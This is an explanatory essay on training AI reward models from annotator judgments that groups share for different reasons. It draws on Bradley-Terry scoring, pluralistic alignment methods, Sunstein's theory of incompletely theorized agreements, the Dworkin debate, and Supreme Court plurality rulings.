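# Training AI on judgments that groups share for different reasons

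## Reward models and verdicts shared for different reasons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs, and developers use the scores to train the system. The reward model learns from human judgments about which outputs are better. The people who make those judgments differ in their morals, politics and religion, so every developer has to settle, on purpose or by default, how to score an answer that some people approve of and others do not. One possible policy is to aim for answers that all the groups accept, whatever their reasons. This policy separates the verdict, a judgment about what should be done or which answer is better, from the justification, the reason a person or group gives for that verdict.

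Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for a job reference stating that a friend managed a team for three years at a company where the friend never worked. Three groups of people all say the assistant should not write it. The first believes lying is wrong, the second thinks a bad hire would harm employers, and the third follows a religion that forbids false witness. They might argue for years about whose reason is right, but the assistant could still decline the request with everyone's approval.

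### From pairwise choices to a score

The usual way to bring human judgments into a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the process in four steps. First, people called annotators rank possible outputs. If several annotators judged the same output, the developers then combine their rankings. Next, they fit a reward model that can score any output, including outputs nobody has ranked. Finally, they adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Annotators usually rank by choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that people recognize acceptable behavior far more easily than they can write down rules for it. Asking for choices is therefore an easy way to learn about standards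 that nobody can fully state.

To turn choices into scores, most developers rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(y) for the score of answer y to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z at

P(y preferred to z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and grows as it falls behind. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores,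 so adding ten points to every answer leaves them unchanged. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

Each record in the usual dataset contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. In the reference case, these are the user's request, the refusal and the letter. A member of any of the three groups produces the same record. It contains the verdict but no justification, and often no information about who gave the verdict.

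Some datasets do collect reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from five countries, with written explanations for 44% of the annotations. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues asked annotators for a graded choice and one or two sentences of justification. But the overall preference label is a rounded average of the three closest grades, so the justifications don't affect it. The team also discarded samples on which even those three grades differed widely, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that somebody had missed something. That is sensible for coding questions, but on moral questions it may remove the cases where people's values differ.

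When annotators disagree, fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote. Halpern and colleagues find that, with unlimited data and an unconstrained score for every answer, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which credits each answer with how often it beats the others. This rule tends to favor compromise answers over polarizing ones, so ordinary training already leans a little toward answers that many kinds of people can accept. The lean depends on having several answers to compare, because with only two, a Borda count is a simple majority vote.

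Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model fits an average of the groups' preferences weighted by group size. They tested the effect of this on two sets of users whose preferences they simulated with GPT-4. When the sets were equally represented, the reward model predicted the first set's choices 67% of the time and the second's 70%. When the first set outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the majority and fell to 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance.

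### Four targets for one pair of answers

An example shows what a developer could aim for instead. Group A makes up 70% of the population and group B 30%. In group A, 95% of people approve of answer X, but only 20% of group B do. Answer Y has 70% approval in each group.

Suppose one group makes up 70% of people and another makes up 30%. Answer X has an approval rate of 0.95 in the larger group and 0.20 in the smaller one, while answer Y has 0.70 in both. Averaging everyone's approval favors X, which scores 0.725 (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20) against 0.70 for Y. A shared-verdict target instead scores an output highly only if every relevant group approves of it, whatever their reasons. The simplest version uses the approval rate of the least approving group as the score, which gives X 0.20 and Y 0.70. Y then leads by 50 percentage points, whereas X leads by 2.5 under averaging.

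We can convert approval rates into pairwise choices by assuming that people who approve of only one answer choose it and everyone else chooses at random. Then 62.5% of A and 25% of B pick X, or 51.25% overall, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 0.05-point lead for X. Reinforcement learning can amplify this small lead because it multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If a developer optimizes strongly for the score (a strength of 50 in the standard formula) and training reaches its theoretical optimum, X becomes twelve times as likely relative to Y as it was before.

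Another option is to train the model to give each answer as often as people would choose it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this distributional pluralism. In the example, the model would answer X about 51% of the time and Y about 49%. A developer can also train a separate reward for each group, and give X to members of A and Y to members of B.

| Target | Output | Average approval | Lowest group's approval |
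|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval | X | 0.725 | 0.20 |
| Shared verdict | Y | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Spread of opinion | X 51%, Y 49% | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Separate rewards | X for A, Y for B | 0.875 | 0.70 |

Separate rewards are best or tied for best in both columns. When an answer affects only the person who asked, this is a strong argument against looking for shared verdicts at all. But a false reference letter also affects the employer who reads it, who has no say in which assistant the applicant uses. A group that saw no harm in such letters would get an assistant that writes them, which would harm people outside the group. Some outputs, such as a public notice or a company-wide rule, must be the same for everyone, so they can't be tailored to each group. Separate rewards also need groups whose members mostly agree, and Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards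 for Pluralistic Alignment* that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

Reproducing the spread of answers makes sense for predicting a survey or for varied creative writing, but it is hard to do. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to match human answers on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with national results. With a standard training method that sampled two answers per question, the model collapsed onto the majority answer and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected method brought the error down to 0.08. Matching the spread seems an odd aim for decisions about conduct. If a tenth of the population approved of false references, the assistant would write one for every tenth person who asked, which probably no group would want.

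A model can also set out the whole range of reasonable views, which the literature calls Overton pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, rightly treat finding one broadly acceptable answer and representing the range of preferences as different tasks. An assistant can describe three positions on car-free streets, their example, but it has to choose between writing the reference and declining.

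The objective in *MaxMin-RLHF* is the closest formal relative of the shared-verdict target. It maximizes the expected reward of whichever group currently does worst. Chakraborty and colleagues tried it with GPT-2 on a population in which 80% wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive reviews but ignored length, while the max-min version produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy test because the two preferences are compatible. The objective also averages reward over many prompts, so a group may do well overall and still reject a particular answer, which a shared-verdict target would not allow. Two other related methods score items by agreement across groups. Group-aware consensus multiplies the groups' estimated shares of agreement, and bridging algorithms favor items approved by people who usually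 disagree.

The target's biggest difficulty is deciding which groups are "relevant". If we add a group C with 1% of the population, none of whom accept either answer, both scores drop to zero. If we merge A and B into one group, X wins again. Whoever draws up the list of groups therefore has great power over the result. Even Y leaves 30% of each group unpersuaded, so any claim that "the group approves" relies on an unstated threshold that somebody chose. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, add that group identity does not uniformly predict how an individual will judge.

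The usual data cannot show whether groups share a verdict either. If each annotator makes one anonymous comparison and the results split evenly, the population may be indifferent or may consist of two camps with strong opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that no method can distinguish these cases with one comparison per person, and that two per person are enough under mild conditions. A developer who wants shared verdicts has to record who chose what, or at least ask the same people more than once.

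Unanimity doesn't guarantee a higher score either. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that a reward model trained with Bradley-Terry can score an answer below its rival even when every voter prefers that answer. Others had proved this for reward models that add up fixed features of an answer, and the new proof extends it to more flexible formulas and to small neural networks. This can happen because one set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons at once, and comparisons that are common, or whose answers differ greatly, affect the fit most. So even if all three groups rejected the false reference, the reward model might still score it higher if thousands of other comparisons had trained the model to reward doing what users ask.

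These constructed cases don't show how often the failure happens in practice. It may be less common in large reward models that learn their own features. But *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) found that, on real annotations, a different fitting method produced 16% fewer violations than the standard one, counting overruled majorities and overruled unanimous choices together. A developer who cares about shared verdicts would do well to check after training whether the reward model preserves them.

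### Levels of agreement

"Do not write this letter" is a verdict on one case. A low-level principle, such as "do not put false statements into documents that other people rely on", is a narrow rule that explains the verdict and is compatible with several general theories. One such theory is that lying violates a duty, another is that actions are wrong when they do more harm than good, and a third is that God has commanded truthfulness. The three groups share the verdict and could probably share the principle, but they disagree about the theory. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreement that stops short of a full theory "incompletely theorized agreement".

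People can agree on a principle without agreeing on particular cases. Two people may both believe in preventing harm and still disagree about the letter, because one of them thinks the friend would do the job well. Pairwise comparisons record only agreement about verdicts. A developer who wants principles has to get them separately, for example by drafting an AI constitution, a written set of principles used to train a model.

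### What the evidence has to settle

Whether reward models should aim at shared verdicts depends partly on what gives those verdicts authority. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to more cases, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may supply evidence about some fact. Or they may have standing to decide, roughly as a small legislature does. On Coyne's account, this third role requires that the annotators be a random or representative sample of the public and that the designers consent to be bound by their decisions. Three groups of contractors applying a company's policy could agree on everything without giving the company any reason to obey them.

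If people who reason in quite different ways all arrive at the same refusal, their agreement might be better evidence that the refusal is correct than the same number of votes from people who think alike. The agreement might also be accidental, if one group's mistaken beliefs happen to offset another's unusual values.

Another issue is coverage, meaning how many important questions have a shared verdict and whether the shared answers are worth having. False references are an easy case. Halpern and colleagues mention the old complaint that rules rewarding broad acceptability favor bland options. Coverage also depends on which answers people see. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of their preferences. If the models never produce the answer that every group could accept, no scoring rule can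 select it.

A shared verdict may not determine what a model should do in a new case. Suppose the friend did work at the company but was fired for theft, and the user wants a letter in which every sentence is true and the theft is not mentioned. People who object to lying may accept the letter. People who worry about employers will not, and the religious group may well split. The reward model will still score the letter, even though the original records are identical for all three groups and contain no sign of this disagreement. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of language models in organizational decisions, found something similar in one of its domains. Models that differed widely in how closely their decision process followed the intended policy reached similar accuracy in their outputs, so testing outputs alone could not show which values a model was applying.

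## The legal theory of agreeing on outcomes without agreeing on theory

Judges regularly face something like the second reference letter. They must rule on a new case that resembles settled ones in some respects, alongside colleagues who would explain the settled cases differently. In his Tanner Lectures at Harvard, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argued that judges manage this by settling who wins and leaving the larger questions open. His *Harvard Law Review* article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) described the strategy more fully: judges agree on the result and on a narrow explanation for it, and when an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. He was mainly describing how courts work, but he also thought they were right to work this way. A developer defending training on shared verdicts would need reasons much like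 his.

### Three kinds of incomplete agreement

People can agree on an abstraction and disagree about its applications. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people are divided on abortion. Constitutions often depend on this kind of agreement. After communism, drafters in Eastern Europe adopted broad provisions and went on to dispute what they meant. American legislators have likewise created regulatory agencies and told them to make "feasible" or "reasonable" rules. The people who later decide what these words require may never have been party to the agreement. An AI constitution that tells a model to be fair is a similar agreement, except that the model decides what "fair" requires.

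People can also agree on a mid-level principle without agreeing on the theory behind it or on how it applies to particular cases. For example, they may accept that government must not discriminate by race but have no common theory of equality. They may also disagree about whether the principle forbids affirmative action, or whether it allows a prison to separate inmates by race when tensions are severe.

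Sunstein is mainly interested in agreement on a particular outcome and on a low-level principle that accounts for it. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, others because species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can all support the same protections. "Low-level" is a relative term, like "big" or "old", and no test separates low-level principles from theories. This kind of agreement is roughly the reverse of the philosopher John Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people agree on political principles but disagree about particulars. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that agreement on abstractions makes it possible to write a constitution and that agreement on particular doctrines and practices makes it possible to live under it.

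The agreement on outcomes that Sunstein defends still includes a reason. Judges almost always give one, and they keep it narrow. In the false reference case, agreeing on both the refusal and the narrow rule against false statements would qualify, but agreeing only on the refusal, as in a pairwise comparison, would not. So a developer who trains on verdicts alone is relying on less agreement than Sunstein had in mind.

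The theory also covers less than it may seem to. Sunstein finds incompletely theorized agreements on both sides of the disputes over affirmative action, the death penalty and health care. Opponents of the death penalty may agree with each other for several different reasons, and so may its supporters. In these disputes people agree only within their own camp, so the country as a whole has no shared verdict.

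His best example of a body that gave up on theory is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines that would reduce unjustified differences between criminal sentences. Some people urged the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved. But the members ranked crimes differently, and sentences might have crept upward as one member after another insisted that a crime was worse than those already ranked. Others urged it to set sentences by their deterrent effect, but no evidence linked small differences in punishment to differences in crime. The commission instead used average past practice as its baseline and gave specific reasons where it departed from it. Stephen Breyer, who served on the commission before joining the Supreme Court, later said it had not worked the whole system out rationally because "we couldn't".

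This case is less clear than the endangered species one. The commissioners agreed to defer to judges' past sentences, rather than finding that they all favored the same sentence for each crime. That is closer to training an AI on the average annotator's judgment than on verdicts that annotators share. Averaging filtered out the extreme sentences, but it would have kept any mistake that most judges made, and Sunstein allows that the commission may have built in past ignorance or prejudice. A developer who falls back on what people have usually preferred runs the same risk.

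### Seven virtues, and what happens to them in training

Sunstein credits these agreements with seven virtues. He was writing about courts, and most of the virtues depend on facts about courts that may not hold for a reward model.

Two of these arguments carry over to AI training fairly easily. The first is that agreements on outcomes let people decide cases when they have no hope of agreeing on principles. A developer needs this as much as a court does, because the reward model has to score the false reference even if nobody has settled the foundations of ethics. The second is that such agreements suit people with limited time and ability, including annotators, though a model has different limits and is not obviously short of time.

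Modest agreements also avoid the crudeness of general theories. A theory that explains free speech entirely by democracy, or property entirely by economic efficiency, will clash with firm judgments about particular cases, because people value things in different ways that no single scale captures. This is a good reason to collect verdicts on many cases instead of writing one master principle. But a reward model trained on these verdicts gives each answer a single number. This puts honesty, kindness and usefulness on the kind of single scale that Sunstein distrusts, and trades them off at rates that nobody chose.

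Sunstein also thinks that judges show respect when they leave each other's deepest convictions alone. They could reaffirm *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that protected abortion rights, without denying that a fetus is a human being. Annotators who work separately and don't know each other's convictions are not showing each other this respect. An assistant could still show some of it to users, by explaining that it won't write the reference because an employer will rely on it, without lecturing them about God or the general welfare. The developer would have to train the explanation as well as the refusal.

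Sunstein limits this respect, and thinks it is appropriate to challenge convictions that rest on demonstrable errors of fact or logic, or that deny the basic dignity of some human beings. A shared-verdict target has no such exception, so a group that rejects an answer out of contempt for the people the answer would help has the same veto as any other, unless the developer excludes that group.

Modest agreements also fit a system that treats decided cases as fixed points. A judge can build on a ruling while disliking the theory behind it, and usually has to, because precedent binds even judges who disagree with it. A past comparison does not bind a reward model in this way, since training may override it to fit the others. Courts can also abandon fixed points. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe*, one of Sunstein's own examples, in 2022, but it had to do so openly, so the change in the law was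 public.

Sunstein's claim about moral change is harder to apply to AI training. He argues that courts can respond to new facts and views because modest agreements leave large questions open. Lawyers once assumed that regulating homosexual conduct was like regulating incest, but later debated the comparison. Analogies can also produce sweeping reform, as when courts extended *Brown v. Board of Education*, the ruling against segregated schools, to segregation elsewhere. New lawsuits bring social changes to a court's attention, but a reward model's parameters stay fixed until someone retrains it, and the developer has to seek out new judgments. Verdicts recorded without reasons make this harder because the developer can't tell from them which old ones depended on a belief that people have since dropped.

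The last virtue of avoiding grand theory is that the people who lose in court "lose a decision, but not the world", Sunstein writes. The court has not rejected their theory, and they may win on another occasion without changing their beliefs.

It is hard to say what would correspond to this in training. Under a shared-verdict target, the losers are the people whose preferred answer another group vetoes. In the earlier example that is group A, which preferred answer X, and its loss may extend beyond that prompt. A narrow ruling covers little beyond its own facts, and the opinion gives later judges some idea of how far it reaches. In a reward model, lowering the score of X may also lower the scores of similar answers, and no document sets a limit. Outvoted annotators also can't argue again, and they usually don't find out that they lost. In court, a litigant can return with a new case and explain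 why it is different, and a dissenting judge can publish an opinion that a later court may adopt.

A developer could keep the minority's judgments on file, publish the cases on which groups split, and let each group submit new cases before the next round of training. It could also test whether training on a contested comparison has changed scores in cases that nobody meant to decide. The standard RLHF pipeline includes none of these steps, so the losing groups keep their theories only in the sense that nobody asked what those theories were.

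### Reasoning by analogy

Judges mostly extend agreements to new cases by analogy, and Sunstein breaks the process into five steps. Here they are with the two reference letters filled in:

1. The settled case has certain features. A user wants a job reference, an employer will rely on it, and it contains a false statement.
2. The new case shares some of these features and adds others. A user wants a reference and an employer will rely on it, but every sentence is true and the letter leaves out that the company fired the friend for theft.
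3. People have a firm view of the settled case: the assistant should refuse.
4. Some low-level principle explains that view.
5. If the principle also covers the new case, the assistant should refuse there too.

The difficulty is in the fourth step. Two principles explain the first refusal equally well: "Do not put false statements into documents that other people rely on", which permits the second letter, and "Do not help to mislead people who are relying on you", which forbids it. Collecting ten thousand more refusals of outright lies wouldn't help, because both principles predict every one of them. The developer needs either a verdict on a case where the principles conflict or a statement of which principle people had in mind.

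Sunstein admits that the method cannot itself determine which similarities matter. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes his 1993 remark that everything is similar to everything else "in infinite ways", so that anyone who draws an analogy needs a theory of which similarities count.

Analogies about facts differ from legal analogies, which are claims about how a case *should* come out. Sunstein owns a German shepherd that is gentle with children, and he expects the next German shepherd to be gentle too. This is a guess about probabilities, and the next dog's behavior could prove it wrong. A reward model's extrapolation looks much more like this guess. It estimates which answer annotators would choose by comparing new answers with ones they have already judged. The estimate may be good, but it doesn't show whether the similarities it relies on ought to matter.

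Judges who agree about all the easy cases can still split at the fourth step. A federal statute set a mandatory thirty-year sentence for anyone who used a firearm in connection with a drug sale. A man named Smith offered to trade a gun for cocaine. Everybody agreed that the statute covered a dealer who threatens someone with a gun. The Supreme Court held in 1993 that it covered Smith as well, partly because bartering a gun also puts a weapon into the hands of people engaged in crime. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that Smith had not used the gun as a weapon. Both sides reasoned by analogy from the same clear cases, and neither offered a general theory of punishment.

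Sunstein sides with Scalia, for an institutional reason. When a new case is plausibly different from the obvious ones, and the legislature probably never considered it, he thinks courts should not stretch the statute to cover it. The legislature can extend the law if it wants to. A Kentucky court reasoned similarly when it declined to apply a ban on baby-selling to surrogacy contracts. A reward model has no such restraint, because it scores every answer. A developer who wanted to copy the courts would need a way to detect plausibly different cases and refer them to people to decide.

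AI developers have one advantage over courts here, because they can ask a sample of the public about the second letter. The legal scholar Edward Levi argued in 1948 that the community's ideas settle which analogies win, but Sunstein objected that Levi never explained how public opinion would reach the judge. A survey would not answer Sunstein's further point that the community is often badly divided on hard cases and has no single wish to report.

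### Dworkin's objection

If verdicts apply to new cases only through a principle, someone should ask whether the principle is right. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges had to answer that question by fitting the principle into a larger theory. In Caputo's description of his method, a judge first drafts several principles that might resolve the case, and drops those that fail to fit most of the important precedents or that state no principle of justice. The judge then picks the remaining principle that shows the community's whole legal record in its best moral light. Dworkin's model is Hercules, an imaginary judge who can take in all the law and think about it for as long as necessary.

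Dworkin's example of courtesy explains why he thought a list of past verdicts could never be enough. To know what courtesy requires in a new setting, you have to know what courtesy is for. You can't work this out from a list of courteous acts alone, because the same act may be polite in one setting and rude in another. Likewise, Hercules would decide the second letter by asking what is wrong with a false reference, not by counting the features it shares with the first. If a false reference is wrong because it abuses the reader's trust, leaving out the theft is probably wrong for the same reason.

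Judgments that groups share can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose all the groups agree that an assistant should not help hide a theft from an employer, and also agree that it may help a seller describe a used car without mentioning an old accident. Each verdict rests on a sensible low-level principle, but the two principles may conflict. Sunstein accepts that reasoning by analogy allows "large pockets of inconsistency". He says the law on sex equality and the law on racial equality may each make sense, yet fit poorly with the law on disability. Someone who tried to derive a more general principle from these cases would at least notice the conflict.

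Sunstein first replies that real judges differ from Hercules in more than speed. They have many cases, little time, and colleagues who reject each other's theories, so a judge who behaved like Hercules would strike them as "a usurper, even an oddball". He adds that precedents come from thousands of people responding to different problems over many decades, and no theory will fit them all. Hercules would have to throw out many decided cases to make the rest cohere, which would damage the system of precedent.

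These arguments are strong for courts but much weaker for AI. A reward model can process far more cases than any judge and does not have to win over colleagues. Its developer can drop inconsistent records from the training data without upsetting anyone who has planned their life around them. Caputo even suggests that a model with a huge working memory and endless patience might be Hercules. The reply about disagreement between people still applies. A model may be able to apply a comprehensive moral theory to every case, but somebody has to choose the theory, and the people who would live with the results do not agree on one.

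Sunstein's reply that a philosophically poor rule can still be the best one available also holds up. Under the *Miranda* rules, American police must tell suspects about their rights before questioning them in custody. Some confessions that follow the warnings are involuntary, and some made without them are voluntary, so the rules match no good account of what "voluntary" means. But courts can apply them reliably, and Sunstein thinks this is reason enough to keep them. A plain rule against false statements in reference letters might be worth keeping for the same reason, even if it allows some misleading ones.

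Sunstein also warns that general principles restrain judges less than they appear to. His example, which Caputo recounts, is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld forced sterilization. Sunstein argues that Holmes reasoned from the public welfare, a principle broad enough to justify almost anything, and never tested it against narrower principles. The example seems to me to count against relying on analogies too, since Holmes also used them and still upheld sterilization.

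Sunstein concedes that incompletely theorized agreements "may be unjust or otherwise wrong", and that agreement on what a rule means does not make the rule good. A law barring people under twenty from working would be bad even if everyone understood it. He also accepts that some cases cannot be decided well, or at all, without a fair amount of theory. He therefore asks judges for a presumption against high theory rather than a taboo, and would let them adopt a theory when they are very sure it is correct. He thinks this may have happened in American antitrust law, where economic efficiency gradually became the organizing idea as judges and scholars worked through the cases.

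In a 2001 article, Caputo reports, Sunstein went further and accepted Dworkin's point that lawyers need principles to tell relevant analogies from irrelevant ones. The article, which was about artificial intelligence, used this point to argue that the programs of the day could not reason like lawyers. After this concession, neither man's position supports extending verdicts without a principle, and the two differ mainly over how general the principle should be and how confident a judge must be before relying on it.

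### Constitutions, cases and the comparison with judges

Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, applies this dispute to AI in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. He posted the paper in May 2026 but wrote most of it in spring 2024, and has since begun working with the team behind one of the methods he discusses. His central claim is that law and AI alignment have the same structure. Judges extrapolate from precedents and models from training data, and people in both fields try to control that extrapolation in situations nobody foresaw.

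Caputo compares Dworkin's theory to Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a second model compares pairs of answers against written principles. Learning patterns from large amounts of text corresponds to Dworkin's test of fit, and the principles then select among the answers those patterns allow. Caputo acknowledges that the match is loose at the first stage. Dworkin's judge rejects any reading of the precedents that states no principle of justice, while a language model in early training absorbs nearly everything.

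One of the experiments he reviews challenges the view that abstractions are useless without cases. Anthropic researchers gave a model a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. It detected harmful answers better than a model trained with ordinary RLHF, although more specific principles gave the developers finer control. But the model took its idea of "good for humanity" from its training data. People with opposed moral views could all accept the phrase and then reject the model's interpretation of it, as usually happens when people agree on abstractions.

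Caputo pairs Sunstein's theory with case-based reasoning, a method from researchers at the University of Washington. They collected legal questions, many from an online advice forum, and wrote several possible AI responses to each. One question concerned legal strategy for a mobile game company. Legal experts discussed which response they preferred and which facts would change their minds, such as many of the players being minors. A language model then wrote new versions of the question that varied those facts, and members of the public judged the responses.

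This procedure directly addresses the weak point in reasoning by analogy. The experts' list of facts is a partial theory of which similarities matter, and the varied questions can separate one principle from another. Applied to reference letters, it would produce one letter with a lie, one with a damaging omission and one with a harmless omission. Caputo would prefer not to let experts define the relevant facts. He suggests having a model generate a wide range of cases and letting a sense of what matters emerge from the public's decisions. That would reduce the experts' power, but no model can vary everything, and its choice of what to vary would implicitly define the relevant facts.

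Caputo's own proposal combines the two methods. People would choose principles for a model, look at sample cases that test those principles, and say how each case should come out. If people who had chosen different principles picked the same outcome, the developer would have found an incompletely theorized agreement. Unlike pairwise comparisons, this would record that the people who agree have different starting points. But when Caputo wrote, the Washington team had not yet trained a language model on its cases, and he calls for experiments to find out which combination works.

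The comparison between models and judges helps identify the problem of extending old decisions to new cases, but it is weaker as a defense of reward models. A judge publishes reasons, and Caputo himself points out that the detailed facts in an opinion help later courts decide which similarities matter. Most annotators are more like jurors, who return a verdict without explaining it. In common-law systems, a jury's verdict settles its own case but sets no precedent, because it contains no reasoning for a later court to apply. Reward-model training turns large numbers of unexplained verdicts into guidance for every future case. The comparison works better for an assistant that states a reason for its refusal, provided that reason actually drives its behavior.

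Courts also belong to a larger system. Sunstein can recommend modesty to judges because he expects elections, legislatures and social movements to take up the fundamental questions, as he thinks they usually have in American history. If an AI developer trains on narrow verdicts and avoids stating any general principle, those questions do not automatically pass to a legislature. They may stay with the company, which chose the cases, the annotators and the list of groups. Public drafting of AI constitutions is one attempt to create an institution where the public can take them up.

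A legal system also has many judges, and when two courts read the same precedents differently, their disagreement shows that the question is hard. A widely used assistant may treat the second reference letter the same way in every conversation, which is fair to the people who ask. But if its reward model has learned the wrong principle, the assistant will make the same mistake every time, and its users will see no conflicting answers to warn them.

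## Court rulings where the judges agreed on the result but not the reasons

Judges on the same court sometimes agree on who wins a case but not on why. On the US Supreme Court, this happens when at least five of the nine justices support a result but no five sign the same explanation. Lawyers call the leading opinion in such a case a plurality opinion. Sanchez (2025), in a thesis on these rulings, reports 213 of them between 1955 and 2010, or 3.3% of the Court's cases. Lower courts still have to apply these rulings, so their later decisions are a practical test of how much guidance a shared result provides when the reasons for it conflict.

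### Voting on issues and voting on results

Suppose a company sues a supplier for breach of contract. The supplier is liable only if the contract was valid and the supplier breached it. Three judges hear the case:

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the supplier breach it? | Is the supplier liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
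| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on each issue and then apply the law, the supplier loses, because majorities find both a valid contract and a breach. If they vote on the result, the supplier wins 2–1, even though a majority rejects each of its two possible defenses. Each judge's views are consistent.

The legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem, now called the doctrinal paradox, in 1986. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalized it to any group that answers logically connected questions. They proved that any voting rule will sometimes leave the group with contradictory answers, or with no answer to some question, if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, counts all members equally, and settles every question by the same method, using only the votes on that question. A group can avoid this by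 deriving the result from its votes on the issues, or by voting only on the result.

Pairwise comparisons are votes on the result. Three annotators might be asked whether an assistant should write a reference letter that hints at a promotion the applicant never received. Each would refuse only if the hint is misleading and an employer would rely on it. If they split as the judges did, two of the three want the letter written, and a reward model trained on their choices will favor writing it. A developer who instead asked the same annotators about each issue separately, and then combined the majority answers, would train the assistant to refuse.

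A shared-verdict target requires every group to accept the result, which is a much stricter requirement than a 2–1 vote. But as in the false reference case, the groups may accept it without a majority agreeing on any one reason.

### A result without a majority reason

The standard real example is *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949). In 1940, Congress let citizens of the District of Columbia sue citizens of a state in federal court, even when the dispute raised no question of federal law. An insurance company from the District used this law to sue a Virginia company, but the Constitution provides for suits between citizens of different states, and the District is not a state.

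The Supreme Court could allow the suit either by treating the District as a state for this purpose or by holding that Congress had the power to open the federal courts to the District's citizens anyway. As Hitt shows in *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* (2016), two justices accepted only the first argument and three others accepted only the second. The remaining four rejected both. The insurance company therefore won 5–4, even though the justices rejected the statehood argument 7–2 and the argument about Congress's power 6–3.

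*Tidewater* settled that companies like this one could sue. It gave much less guidance on related questions, such as whether Congress could also send federal courts other kinds of suits that the Constitution doesn't list. The reasoning of the three justices who relied on Congress's power suggested that it could, but the other six rejected that reasoning. A lower court that counted votes on the reasons would conclude that Congress lacked this power, even though the ruling upheld an act of Congress. Hitt cites earlier legal scholarship that found the decision confused the lower courts.

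### The narrowest grounds

In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court said that when no single rationale for a result has five votes, lower courts may treat the position of the justices who supported the result "on the narrowest grounds" as the Court's holding.

*Marks* applied this rule to *Memoirs v. Massachusetts*, a 1966 obscenity case. As JD Supra explains in *How do the lower courts apply a Supreme Court decision*, three justices signed the plurality opinion, and three more supported the result on broader grounds. Roughly speaking, those three would protect any book that the plurality would. A lower court that used the plurality's test could therefore be confident that six justices would have supported the outcome.

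Let A be the set of future cases in which one opinion would favor the claimant, and B the set in which the other opinion would. If A lies entirely inside B, A is narrower, and both camps support the claimant in every case in A. If A and B only partly overlap, neither is narrower. The camps agree about the cases in the overlap but disagree about those in only one set. This is the situation after *Tidewater*, because neither winning ground contains the other.

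The Court ran into this difficulty in *Freeman v. United States* (2011). Some prisoners had accepted plea bargains that specified a sentence, and the Sentencing Commission later lowered the recommended range for their crimes. The Court had to decide whether these prisoners could ask for shorter sentences. Four justices said they could if the judge had relied on the old range when accepting the bargain. Justice Sonia Sotomayor said they could do so only if the agreement itself used that range. The other four justices would have denied relief.

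Some appeals courts followed Sotomayor because her test would help fewer prisoners. Others objected that her reasoning was not a narrower version of the plurality's, since she looked at the agreement and the plurality looked at the judge's decision. *What Happens When Five Supreme Court Justices Can't Agree?* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) calls these the "results" and "reasoning" approaches. It reports the objection that comparing results can bind lower courts to an opinion that most justices reject. Comparing reasoning avoids this, but the reported objection is that it may leave lower courts with no useful guidance from many, perhaps most, plurality decisions.

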